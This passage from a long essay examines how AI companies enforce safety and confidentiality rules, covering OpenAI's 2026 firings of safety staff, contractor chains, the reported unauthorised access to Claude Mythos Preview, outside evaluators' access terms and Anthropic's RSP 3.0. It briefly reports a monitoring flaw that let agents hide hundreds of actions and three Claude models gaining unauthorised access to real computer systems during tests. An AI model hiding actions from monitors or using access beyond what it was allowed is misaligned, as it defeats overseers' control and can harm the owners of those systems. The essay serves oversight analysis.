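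OpenAI hasn't shown what information left the company, who received it or which written rule forbade sharing it. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside, and Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information. But they haven't shown that OpenAI fired them for their views. The deleted messages might have proved a leak or just as easily cleared all three, but neither side can use them now.

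Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the stated grounds looked like a pretext because the three people caught in the leak inquiry were given weak and differing reasons in simultaneous meetings. That is reasonable, though the three could have broken different rules. The timing also fits both explanations. The inquiry followed a news story about a secret model design, as a real leak inquiry would, but it also followed months of criticism from the people it caught. Staff who worry about a hidden danger tend to know about it, argue about it and talk to outside experts, so a search for the source of a story about that danger would probably lead to them first, even if nobody in charge wished them harm.

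Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on October 29. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They set a deadline of November 13, but OpenAI does not appear to have answered in public. On November 16 the company announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) reports that all three former employees saw these agreements as a retreat from Sam Altman's September promise of employee-like access. *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (Infobae, 2026) reports that in early December the research chief of Apollo Research, one of the assessors, complained that OpenAI was not providing the promised access. OpenAI's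 research chief, Mark Chen, called the complaint a misrepresentation. The three had feared that OpenAI would use their firings to end its work with METR altogether, but it has not done so.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had previously fired safety staff after a leak inquiry. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on it. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what the company accused them of leaking.

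thezvi's *OpenAI #8* summarises the account Aschenbrenner later gave on a podcast. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its technology, and had taken his concerns to the board. He had also declined to sign the letter in which most of OpenAI's staff demanded the board's resignation after it fired Altman. The leak OpenAI identified was a brainstorming document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He says he removed anything sensitive first. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. It also told him he had not been forthcoming during the inquiry.

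Aschenbrenner believes the security warning was the real reason OpenAI fired him. A company spokeswoman said in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure, and that OpenAI disagreed with claims he had since made about its work (reported in Hungarian in Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára*, 2024). He has given a much longer account than OpenAI has, which makes his version easier to believe than it might otherwise be.

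In both cases, staff worried about safety sent outside researchers material that they believed contained no secrets, and the company treated contact with those researchers as a breach. But OpenAI gave Aschenbrenner a specific reason, which he could repeat to people who then judged whether one line about planning justified dismissing him. thezvi observes that the explanation made OpenAI look worse, and suggests that this may have influenced how it handled the 2026 case. If so, OpenAI learned to explain less, which made its next dismissals harder to check.

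### Telling discipline from retaliation

Whether a dismissal is retaliatory depends on the company's motive, which outsiders can't observe, but they can often observe how the company made its decision. Labour arbitrators in the United States have long examined how companies decide to dismiss unionised workers, whose contracts usually require "just cause" for a dismissal. In 1966 the arbitrator Carroll Daugherty set out seven questions covering advance notice, the fairness of the investigation, equal treatment and whether the penalty fits the offence. Engineers at AI companies rarely have such contracts, but a company can adopt the questions voluntarily. Five tests of this kind apply well to the 2026 case.

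**A clear prior rule.** OpenAI calls its policies on sensitive information clear but hasn't published the parts that it says the three broke. Staff at an AI company don't need a detailed policy to know that a secret model design is confidential. The rules for talking to outside safety researchers look much less clear. OpenAI had made Korbak the contact for METR, and METR had hired Greenblatt. The company had not approved Signal, but that isn't the same as forbidding it. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". The case that OpenAI had a clear rule is strong if the offence was sending Greenblatt a design, but weak if it was talking to him on Signal.

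**Written reasons.** The three say they never received a written explanation of what they mishandled. If that is true, OpenAI fails on this point. It may have good reasons to keep the details from the public, including the privacy of the people involved and the secrecy of the information, but neither prevents it from writing to the person it dismissed. It could specify, for example, which design the employee described, to whom and when, and which numbered rule this broke. Korbak could then have denied the allegation, explained it or published it.

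**Equal treatment.** Korbak says people across Silicon Valley regard disappearing messages as basic security practice. If the inquiry found 40 employees discussing work on Signal and OpenAI dismissed only the three best-known critics, retaliation would be the most likely explanation. If OpenAI dismissed everyone who had sent design details outside the company, whatever their opinions, a charge of retaliation would be hard to support. OpenAI questioned other people during the inquiry, but it has not said how many had broken a rule or what happened to them. Wang's case also raises the issue of equal treatment, because the company says it forgives good-faith mistakes and she says she reported hers at once.

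**Proportion.** An employer would normally give a warning for using an unapproved messaging app, and would remove an access right that its IT department had failed to remove. OpenAI could also have taken Korbak off the METR investigation. Instead, it went directly to dismissal for all three. That would be proportionate if someone had knowingly given away one of the company's most valuable secrets, and OpenAI's claim of repeated violations would also help justify it. Outsiders can't say whether the penalty was proportionate without knowing what the information was.

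**A route of appeal.** The three published a letter to OpenAI's board and its safety committees, but they have not described any formal way to challenge the decision, and OpenAI said that a "back and forth" would not be productive. An appeal is the easiest of the five safeguards to combine with secrecy. A retired judge, or a director with no role in the inquiry, could sign a confidentiality agreement, read the evidence, hear the employee and publish only the result. Colleagues would then know that someone outside the management chain had reviewed the evidence.

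In Britain, the official code on dismissals already tells employers to investigate, inform the employee of the allegation in writing and offer an appeal, and tribunals take the code into account. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would have taken a legal risk by dismissing long-serving researchers the way the three say OpenAI dismissed them.

California's AI safety law gives some protection against retaliation, but it may not cover a case like this one. It applies to employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, a limit that *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes to late amendments. It protects them when they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law itself, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. METR and Redwood Research are not among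 these recipients. Balesni's conversation with a senior executive is more likely to qualify, though a proposal about how the whole industry should design its models might not count as a report of a specific danger.

If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. It would need written reasons and records of equal treatment to do that, so a company that acts fairly also keeps them in its own interest. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, senators pointed out that OpenAI requires its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI follows the same practices itself.

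### Secrecy and colleagues' willingness to speak

OpenAI has secrets that people are trying to obtain. On October 13, 2026, the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive meeting room. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* reports that, according to court filings, the engineer had also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' travel plans. No court has ruled on the charge. Staff had also warned management since before late 2022 that anyone with access to the company's main code store could read details of projects they didn't work on. A company in that position can't ignore a leak just because the suspects meant well. A safety researcher can misjudge what is sensitive, and a design leaked for a good reason helps rivals as much as one stolen by a spy.

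A visible dismissal also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, and Wang worries that staff will be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on. This evidence is second-hand and comes from people in dispute with the company. thezvi notes that people still at OpenAI had not commented on the firings, which could be due to fear, loyalty or a sensible reluctance to discuss a case they know little about.

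The deterrence formula gives a reason to take the worry seriously, because the same threat silences a cautious employee much more easily than it stops a dishonest one. The engineer who fakes a test stands to gain $60,000, so the threat has to be fairly credible to work. An employee who might tell an auditor about a worrying result usually gains nothing except a clear conscience. If that employee has the same $2.1 million at stake and sees even a 1% chance that the conversation will end in dismissal, speaking has an expected cost of $21,000. Vague reasons make this worse, because colleagues who don't know what the three did can't be sure they aren't doing it too.

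Telling staff clearly what they may share burdens a company far less than setting clear punishments. Anthropic tells its staff to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model architectures, so an employee can answer an auditor's question without guessing. OpenAI could add an approved messaging channel that keeps records and name a person to answer questions about borderline material within a day. Employees who followed those steps would be safe from discipline, while anyone who bypassed them would have a much weaker excuse. Genuine leaks would also be easier to investigate because there would be fewer innocent private chats to sort through.

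### Which rules companies punish people for breaking

Publicly known sanctions against AI company staff have mostly concerned information and criticism of the company. The table lists the cases already described and one more. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* cites a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica.

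| Person | Sanction | Stated ground | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Prison and fine, under appeal | Theft of trade secrets | Confidentiality |
| Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, OpenAI | Dismissal | Leaking information | Confidentiality |
| Sarah Wynn-Williams, formerly of Meta | Arbitration order and penalties | Criticising the company | Non-disparagement |
| Safety executive, OpenAI | Dismissal | Discrimination against a colleague, which she denies | Workplace conduct |
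| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, OpenAI | Dismissal | Mishandling sensitive information | Confidentiality |
| Engineer charged in October 2026, OpenAI | Arrest | Secret recording | Confidentiality |

None of these people lost a job for skipping a required evaluation, releasing a model without approval or leaving a safety filter switched off. Such breaches do happen. Anthropic admitted to late and incomplete evaluations in 2024, and someone at xAI got around a review to change Grok's instructions in May 2025. xAI never named the person, so outsiders can't tell whether they were penalized.

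The list is a biased sample because leaks are more likely to become public than a quiet warning to a careless tester. Companies may regularly discipline people for safety lapses without anyone outside hearing of it. Confidentiality rules are also easier to enforce, because they are backed by signed agreements and trade-secret law, and there is usually one identifiable person who sent the file. A missed evaluation often has several causes, such as a shortage of chips or a manager who moved the launch date, so punishing the last engineer involved would be unfair and would teach everyone else to hide delays. Some confidentiality rules are also safety rules, since a stolen model can do harm wherever it runs.

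These explanations do not fully account for cases in which a manager overrules a warning. According to the House members' letter, which relies on The New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. OpenAI is not reported to have penalised anyone for that decision. The decision may not have broken any written rule, in which case the policy was too weak, or it may have broken one that nobody could enforce against the executives.

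A company that wants staff to believe it takes both safety and confidentiality rules seriously could publish yearly counts, without names, of the people it warned, reassigned or dismissed for breaking each. If the safety count stayed at zero year after year while the confidentiality count kept growing, engineers would worry more about breaking confidentiality rules than safety rules.

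## Contractors, vendors and partner organisations

The threat of dismissal works on an AI company's engineers largely because they have so much to lose. Many of the people who rate a model's answers or write its training examples work for a vendor, an outside firm that supplies workers or services. A contractor who earns $40 an hour for 20 hours a week and needs a month to find replacement work would lose about $3,200. At a 5% chance of being caught and dropped, the contractor's expected loss is $160, compared with $105,000 for the engineer with $2 million in unvested equity.

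The company's other ways of securing compliance are also weaker with contractors. It didn't interview the contractor, so it couldn't select for shared values, and it has no promotion to offer. Contractors usually get less training than staff, and those who work from home may never meet an employee whose respect they want to keep. A team leader at the vendor hands out the next assignment, so the contractor has good reason to please the team leader even when doing so conflicts with the AI company's rules.

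Contractors are also less likely to report what they see. Anthropic wrote its noncompliance policy for employees and only encourages contractors to use it. When the company ran 133 million contractor chats without its biological-weapons filters, some contractors might have noticed and reported the problem, but only if they knew the filters should have been on and whom to tell.

Outsiders often can't find out which firms do this work. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI no points on whether it discloses its five largest sources of new human-made training data, because the company provided no information.

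### When a contractor is legally an employee

A company could close much of this gap by training contractors itself, setting their hours and supervising them like staff. In the United States, doing so could make the company their legal employer, regardless of their job label in the contract.

Whether a worker counts as an employee or a contractor depends on which law applies. For federal taxes and many benefit plans, the main test is whether the company has the right to control how people do the work, as well as the result. Under federal wage law, the test is whether workers really run their own businesses or depend economically on the company. To decide this, courts look at control, the chance of profit or loss, the worker's own investment and skill, and how permanent the relationship is.

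California labour law is stricter and, for most purposes, presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in the same kind of work. Some occupations and some contracts between businesses are exempt. Without an exemption, an AI company would struggle to meet the second condition for a freelancer who tests its models, because testing models is part of its usual business. The company may also count as a joint employer of a vendor's employee if it shares control over matters such as pay, supervision and dismissal.

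In the 1980s Microsoft used freelancers, including software testers, who worked on the same teams as its staff and often under the same managers. The freelancers had signed agreements that they were independent contractors and would get no benefits. The tax authorities decided that they were employees, and the workers sued for benefits that included the right to buy Microsoft stock at a discount. Microsoft settled in 2000 for about $97 million.

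A company can still protect its own systems, because requiring a security key or forbidding people to copy files is weaker evidence of employment than dictating hours and methods. But the risk of being found to be the contractors' legal employer gives managers a reason to leave day-to-day supervision to the vendor, so the people who best understand a safety rule have less contact with those who must follow it. California's AI safety law protects certain employees from retaliation for reporting dangers, and a contractor might have to prove that they were one of those employees before the law protected them.

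### Putting the rules into contracts

The usual substitute for direct authority is a flow-down clause, a contract term that obliges a vendor to impose the client's rules on its own workers and subcontractors. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) reprints a term close to this from OpenAI's contracts with outside testers. The tester must keep OpenAI's information secret, and its duties include "implementing and enforcing procedures to minimize the possibility of unauthorized use or disclosure". The tester must therefore police its own people, but it can choose how. A stricter clause would require every worker to sign the same terms before getting an account, and every subcontract to repeat the requirement.

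A client needs other terms, such as audit rights, to check whether the vendor complies. It could then pick 20 of the vendor's 400 workers and ask for their signed terms and training records. It could also set minimum security requirements, such as separate work laptops. The client can apply some controls without relying on the vendor. For example, it can require each worker to pass a short course before receiving a personal account, limit that account to one project, and have it expire when the assignment ends.

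If something goes wrong, the client can suspend one worker or the whole vendor while it investigates, and end the contract if the findings are serious enough. But a vendor with a lot to lose may hide a breach. If a contract is worth $5 million in profit and reporting a breach carries a 20% chance of losing it, reporting has an expected cost of $1 million. If the client would discover a hidden breach only 5% of the time, hiding it has an expected cost of $250,000, even if discovery always ends the contract. The client can reverse this incentive by promising not to terminate over a breach that the vendor reports within 24 hours and contains, while keeping the right to terminate over concealment.

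### Following one rule down the chain

Even a well-drafted clause can become much weaker before it reaches a worker. The table traces an invented but ordinary rule that nobody may pass on login details or technical information about an unreleased model.

| Who receives the rule | What happens to it | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company's staff | The security team explains that a stranger could use such details to reach the model | The company can discipline or dismiss them |
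| The vendor | Its lawyers sign a long contract, and a manager reads a summary | The company can suspend, terminate or sue the vendor |
| A subcontractor | It gets the vendor's standard secrecy terms, without the explanation | The vendor can, but the AI company usually has no contract with it |
| The worker | The worker clicks "accept" on a general notice | The subcontractor can stop offering work, and the AI company can close the account |

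The worker at the end of the chain knows that some information is secret, but may not realise that this could include a model's name or web address. If 10% of workers miss the rule at each of the three handovers, about 73% will hear of it. Reports of breaches have to go back through the same firms. If one in five is lost at each handover, the AI company receives roughly half.

Punishment becomes less certain in the same way. A worker who posts the information in a group chat has no job at the AI company to lose. The company can complain to the vendor, which can complain to the subcontractor, which can drop the worker, who may then sign up with another vendor. The company can sue the worker directly under trade-secret law, but a lawsuit would cost far more than the worker could pay. The company could have each worker sign a one-page agreement directly with it, with examples of what counts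 as secret. That would restore most of the lost knowledge of what workers must keep secret, although it would do little to increase the small penalty for disclosing it.

### The unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let the companies fix their own systems before attackers got similar tools. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* lists Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia among them. Later that month Bloomberg reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that a few unauthorised users had also gained access to the model.

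Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* gives a fuller account based on Bloomberg's reporting. A worker at one of Anthropic's contractors already had access to some of the company's services. The group guessed where Mythos was online from how Anthropic had named earlier models, which it had reportedly learned from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. The worker then let colleagues in. They reportedly avoided cybersecurity questions and asked Mythos for simple things like websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. They may also have had access to other Anthropic models.

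Anthropic confirmed much less than the press reported. The day after Bloomberg's story, it told CBS News that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had found no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems. The claims about Mercor and the harmless websites came only from press reports. Anthropic could presumably check the claim about the websites against its usage logs. Even if that claim is true, the model was built to find software flaws and would have been dangerous in the hands of a group that wanted to use it for that.

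If the reported account is right, the main failure was in how accounts were restricted. A vendor's login should give access only to what the vendor's project needs, so that a user who correctly guesses another model's location still can't reach it. A flow-down clause could have made clear that the worker was breaking a rule, but the group was reportedly already trying not to get caught.

Neither CBS News nor Tom's Hardware names the worker or the vendor whose environment the group used, or reports a penalty for either. Anthropic may have quietly closed accounts or ended a contract, but an unpublicised penalty does little to deter other contractors. By contrast, engineers across the industry could read about OpenAI's dismissals.

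### Mercor and Meta's pause

The consequences for Mercor are better known. According to Tom's Hardware, hackers used a compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source tool, to get in and allegedly stole about four terabytes of data, including job candidates' profiles and personal information. Mercor now faces several class actions over the breach, and Meta paused its contracts with the company.

Tom's Hardware, citing TechCrunch, also reports that LiteLLM had allegedly relied on fake security credentials from one of its own suppliers. A certificate can lead a client to stop questioning a vendor's security, even though it can't give a hacker access. A client with audit rights should therefore sometimes run its own security tests on a vendor.

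Meta's pause was a sanction on a firm, and an example of what Etzioni calls remunerative power, since Meta withheld business. Meta didn't have to go to court, and the pause hurt the people who decide how much Mercor spends on security. Other vendors could see it and learn from it. The pause was probably also a precaution, because no client would want to send more data to a company that had just lost some, so it's hard to say how far Meta meant it as punishment.

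The pause also shows that a sanction on a firm can harm people who were not at fault. Contractors on Meta's projects presumably lost paid work, although they had no say in Mercor's security and some may have had their own data stolen. To avoid this, a client could keep paying for finished work during a suspension and require the vendor to pass the money on. If an investigation found someone responsible, the client could also ask for that person's removal before resuming the contract.

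### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Evaluators are a harder case, because an AI company has to give them secrets and let them criticise it. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. They found several, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this.

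Anthropic went further on October 15, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company also encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research. The table compares the terms.

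| | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six, ongoing | Two, for three weeks | Six, for four months |
| Working conditions | Anthropic laptops and office space | Escorted, with OpenAI devices that stayed on site | Work inside the company |
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Internal code and documentation | Relevant code, data and model versions, for agreed questions, models and periods |
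| Whom they may talk to | Staff generally | Some technical staff | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| What they may publish | Their own findings, with no company veto | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Two reports with their own conclusions |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR may dispute in public | At OpenAI's request, and the evaluators couldn't disclose them | Confidential material, but not merely because it is unfavourable |

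The first two columns differ partly because they describe different jobs. The OpenAI pilot tested one system, while METR's work at Anthropic covers the company's risks, incidents and practices. METR had also sent one person to Anthropic for a three-week test of its agent monitoring, with results published in March 2026. That earlier test would be a fairer comparison with the pilot.

OpenAI's November terms are a better test of what it will allow, because Sam Altman had already promised employee-like access. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest staff to interview but OpenAI selects them. If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it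 won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Publishing what staff say is harder still. Under the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation to publish that. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions.

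This rule has a legitimate purpose, since an engineer can be wrong. The approved list is harder to defend. An employee who knows about a skipped test may not be on the list. They may also be reluctant to ask for permission to talk, because two of the three people OpenAI dismissed in October say the company faulted their contact with outsiders. OpenAI could protect its designs as Anthropic does, by listing the subjects employees may not discuss and letting any employee discuss the rest.

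The other three assessors have narrower tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) and can set its own priorities there. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi notes that none of the four will do the main job of an embedded evaluator, which is to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

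Anthropic gives most partners less access than it gives METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.

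The law doesn't yet settle how much access is enough. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

### Keeping secrets while staying independent

A partner can keep a company's secrets and still be independent if the company controls which facts are released but not what the partner concludes. Suppose an evaluator finds that a monitor misses 30% of agents' forbidden actions because of a design flaw. The company has a good reason to remove a description of the flaw, which an attacker could use, but no comparable reason to remove the 30% figure or hide that it removed something.

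OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts required testers to get its written approval before publishing, and defined confidential information to include both their work and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and never made payment depend on the results. Still, needing approval gives testers another reason to be lenient, besides wanting to be hired again.

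Secrecy can also hide much of the evidence for a published conclusion. In November 2026 METR published a review of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as saying that "some of the key findings that most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted", so readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. The article adds that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis doesn't obviously count as customer data, legal advice or model architecture, so either the permitted categories of redaction are broader than these or this review had different terms.

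METR could at least tell readers that the missing material mattered. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR by contrast told readers that, except where the report noted otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Every evaluator's contract should allow both kinds of statement, since neither reveals any secrets.

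The exclusion of model architecture is more troubling because some designs hide more of a model's reasoning than others. Mikita Balesni had been campaigning about this at OpenAI. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that companies and evaluators often disagree over information that is both valuable property and relevant to risk. As a compromise, two or three named evaluators could inspect the design on a machine that stays in the company's building, and publish only whether the design makes monitoring harder.

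Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't do this job. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would force METR to withdraw from much of its work on Anthropic. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

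Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms, and giving up the veto answers part of the criticism. METR also shouldn't need Anthropic's fees, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It has been willing to voice unwelcome conclusions too. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, said publicly that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own RSP. But Gyges is right that METR can't compel Anthropic to keep giving it access. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally, and a team that uses its laptops, offices and systems does depend on it operationally. A fixed term, with a public explanation required if the company ends it early, would make the access harder to withdraw.

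A company has less need of threats to keep an organisation like METR discreet, because after one serious leak METR could lose access to several AI companies at once, a much larger penalty than any single contract could impose. Carelessness is the bigger danger. METR (2026) describes using software to detect compromised accounts and unauthorised access to data, periodically reviewing who has access, and running security tests and audits at least once a year. It also disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for running public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit, and that in May other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes that the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. The stolen key did limited damage because it gave access only to models that the public could already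 use.

Testing can also go wrong without a leak or theft. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests in 2026 after three Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. It resumed them under new controls. Anthropic could suspend partners' work to contain a risk without having to find a partner at fault.

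### Customers and cloud providers

Customers accept usage terms, and the AI company's main sanction is to cut off access. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in the summer of 2025. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to reverse engineer its services or use them to build competing products or train competing models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model* reports, citing Wired, that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing and safety-related prompts. An Anthropic spokesperson called OpenAI's use a direct violation. OpenAI said that testing rivals' systems was standard in the industry and helped improve safety.

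Anthropic enforced its terms without needing a court or OpenAI's agreement. But those terms protected its business, and some of the conduct it objected to was safety testing. As with the publicly known dismissals, the clearest example of enforcement doesn't involve a safety rule.

A company can enforce its terms only if it can see how customers use the model, but some business customers insist that it keep no record of what they type. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines this no-record arrangement with automated monitoring for misuse. The system could catch misuse as it happens, but investigators would have fewer records to review afterwards.

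An early customer with thousands of employees poses the same problem as a vendor. If a bank gets access to a model like Mythos, the usage terms bind the bank, and its managers have to pass them on to its engineers. The AI company can rely less on those managers by asking for a list of named users, giving each a separate account and requiring the bank to report anyone who leaves the project.

Cloud providers are the hardest partners to discipline. Some sell access to AI companies' models, so they have to pass the usage terms on to customers the AI company may never deal with directly. Some also host the models on machines that their own staff maintain. An AI company can ask for encryption, access logs and audits, but it can credibly threaten to leave only if it has other providers to turn to. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing power, and was one of the first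 companies to receive its Mythos model. If an Amazon engineer misused Mythos, Anthropic could close the engineer's account within minutes, but it could hardly end the whole relationship without losing chips that its own models run on.

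## Enforcing the policy against the company's leaders

An AI company has even more trouble punishing its own chief executive than a cloud provider it depends on. The chief executive helps write the safety policy, decides how to apply it and has authority over most of the people who might object. This could weaken enforcement on everyone else, by the following argument:

1. Leaders can change, waive or interpret the policy that binds their staff.
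2. Staff who see them do so respect the policy less.
3. So a company can enforce the policy on its staff only if something also limits its leaders.

The first premise combines three powers that staff may judge differently. A leader who changes a rule normally has to publish the new one, which then applies to everybody. A waiver exempts a single decision and may stay secret. A leader who reinterprets a rule can get the same result as a waiver while denying that anyone waived it.

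### Changing the rules: RSP 3.0

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. No executive can change the policy alone, but the Trust has no veto. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, but doesn't have to give the public advance notice.

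The largest change came with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. Earlier versions defined "AI Safety Levels", which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. If Anthropic's models outpaced its safeguards, the company was supposed to stop. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, quotes the 2023 policy's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training".

This promise was never quite unconditional, though many readers thought it was. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

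Version 3.0 removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic clearly has the lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with similarly capable models can already make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs.

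Neither commitment applies in the race people worry about most, where Anthropic and a careless rival are both three months from such a model. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments don't cover, but it doesn't promise to.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that one company can't control the total risk. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than expected, because tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. Some of the strictest safeguards looked impossible for one company to build alone. The company says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

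Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause. They were critical of version 3.0 at first but became more favourable. They think it is better to drop a promise openly than to keep one the company would not follow, and they value the new Risk Reports. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

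Harsher criticism came from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, which published a statement called "MisAnthropic" on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the statement's supporters included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and that they accused the company of exploiting a reputation for safety while retreating from its commitments. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode made a similar complaint. Dario Amodei responded by listing decisions that had been costly for Anthropic, including strict biological filters and the delay of its Mythos model. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these were costly.

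Amodei's list shows that the company sometimes chooses safety over revenue. It doesn't address the complaint about the RSP, because a binding policy is supposed to constrain leaders when they would rather not choose safety. Anthropic could also have replaced the pause with smaller promises that don't depend on rivals. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval for every model above a certain capability.

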